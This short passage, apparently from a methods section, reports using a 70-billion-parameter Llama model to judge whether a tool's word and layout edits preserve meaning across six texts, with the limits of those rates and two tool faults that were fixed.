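Care over synonyms and stop words does not guarantee that an edit preserves meaning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters compared texts before and after each edit and judged that word edits kept the meaning 74% of the time and layout edits always did. These rates come from only six short texts, so they are too rough to use for correcting a failure rate. The check also revealed two faults in the tool's edits, which the developers then fixed.
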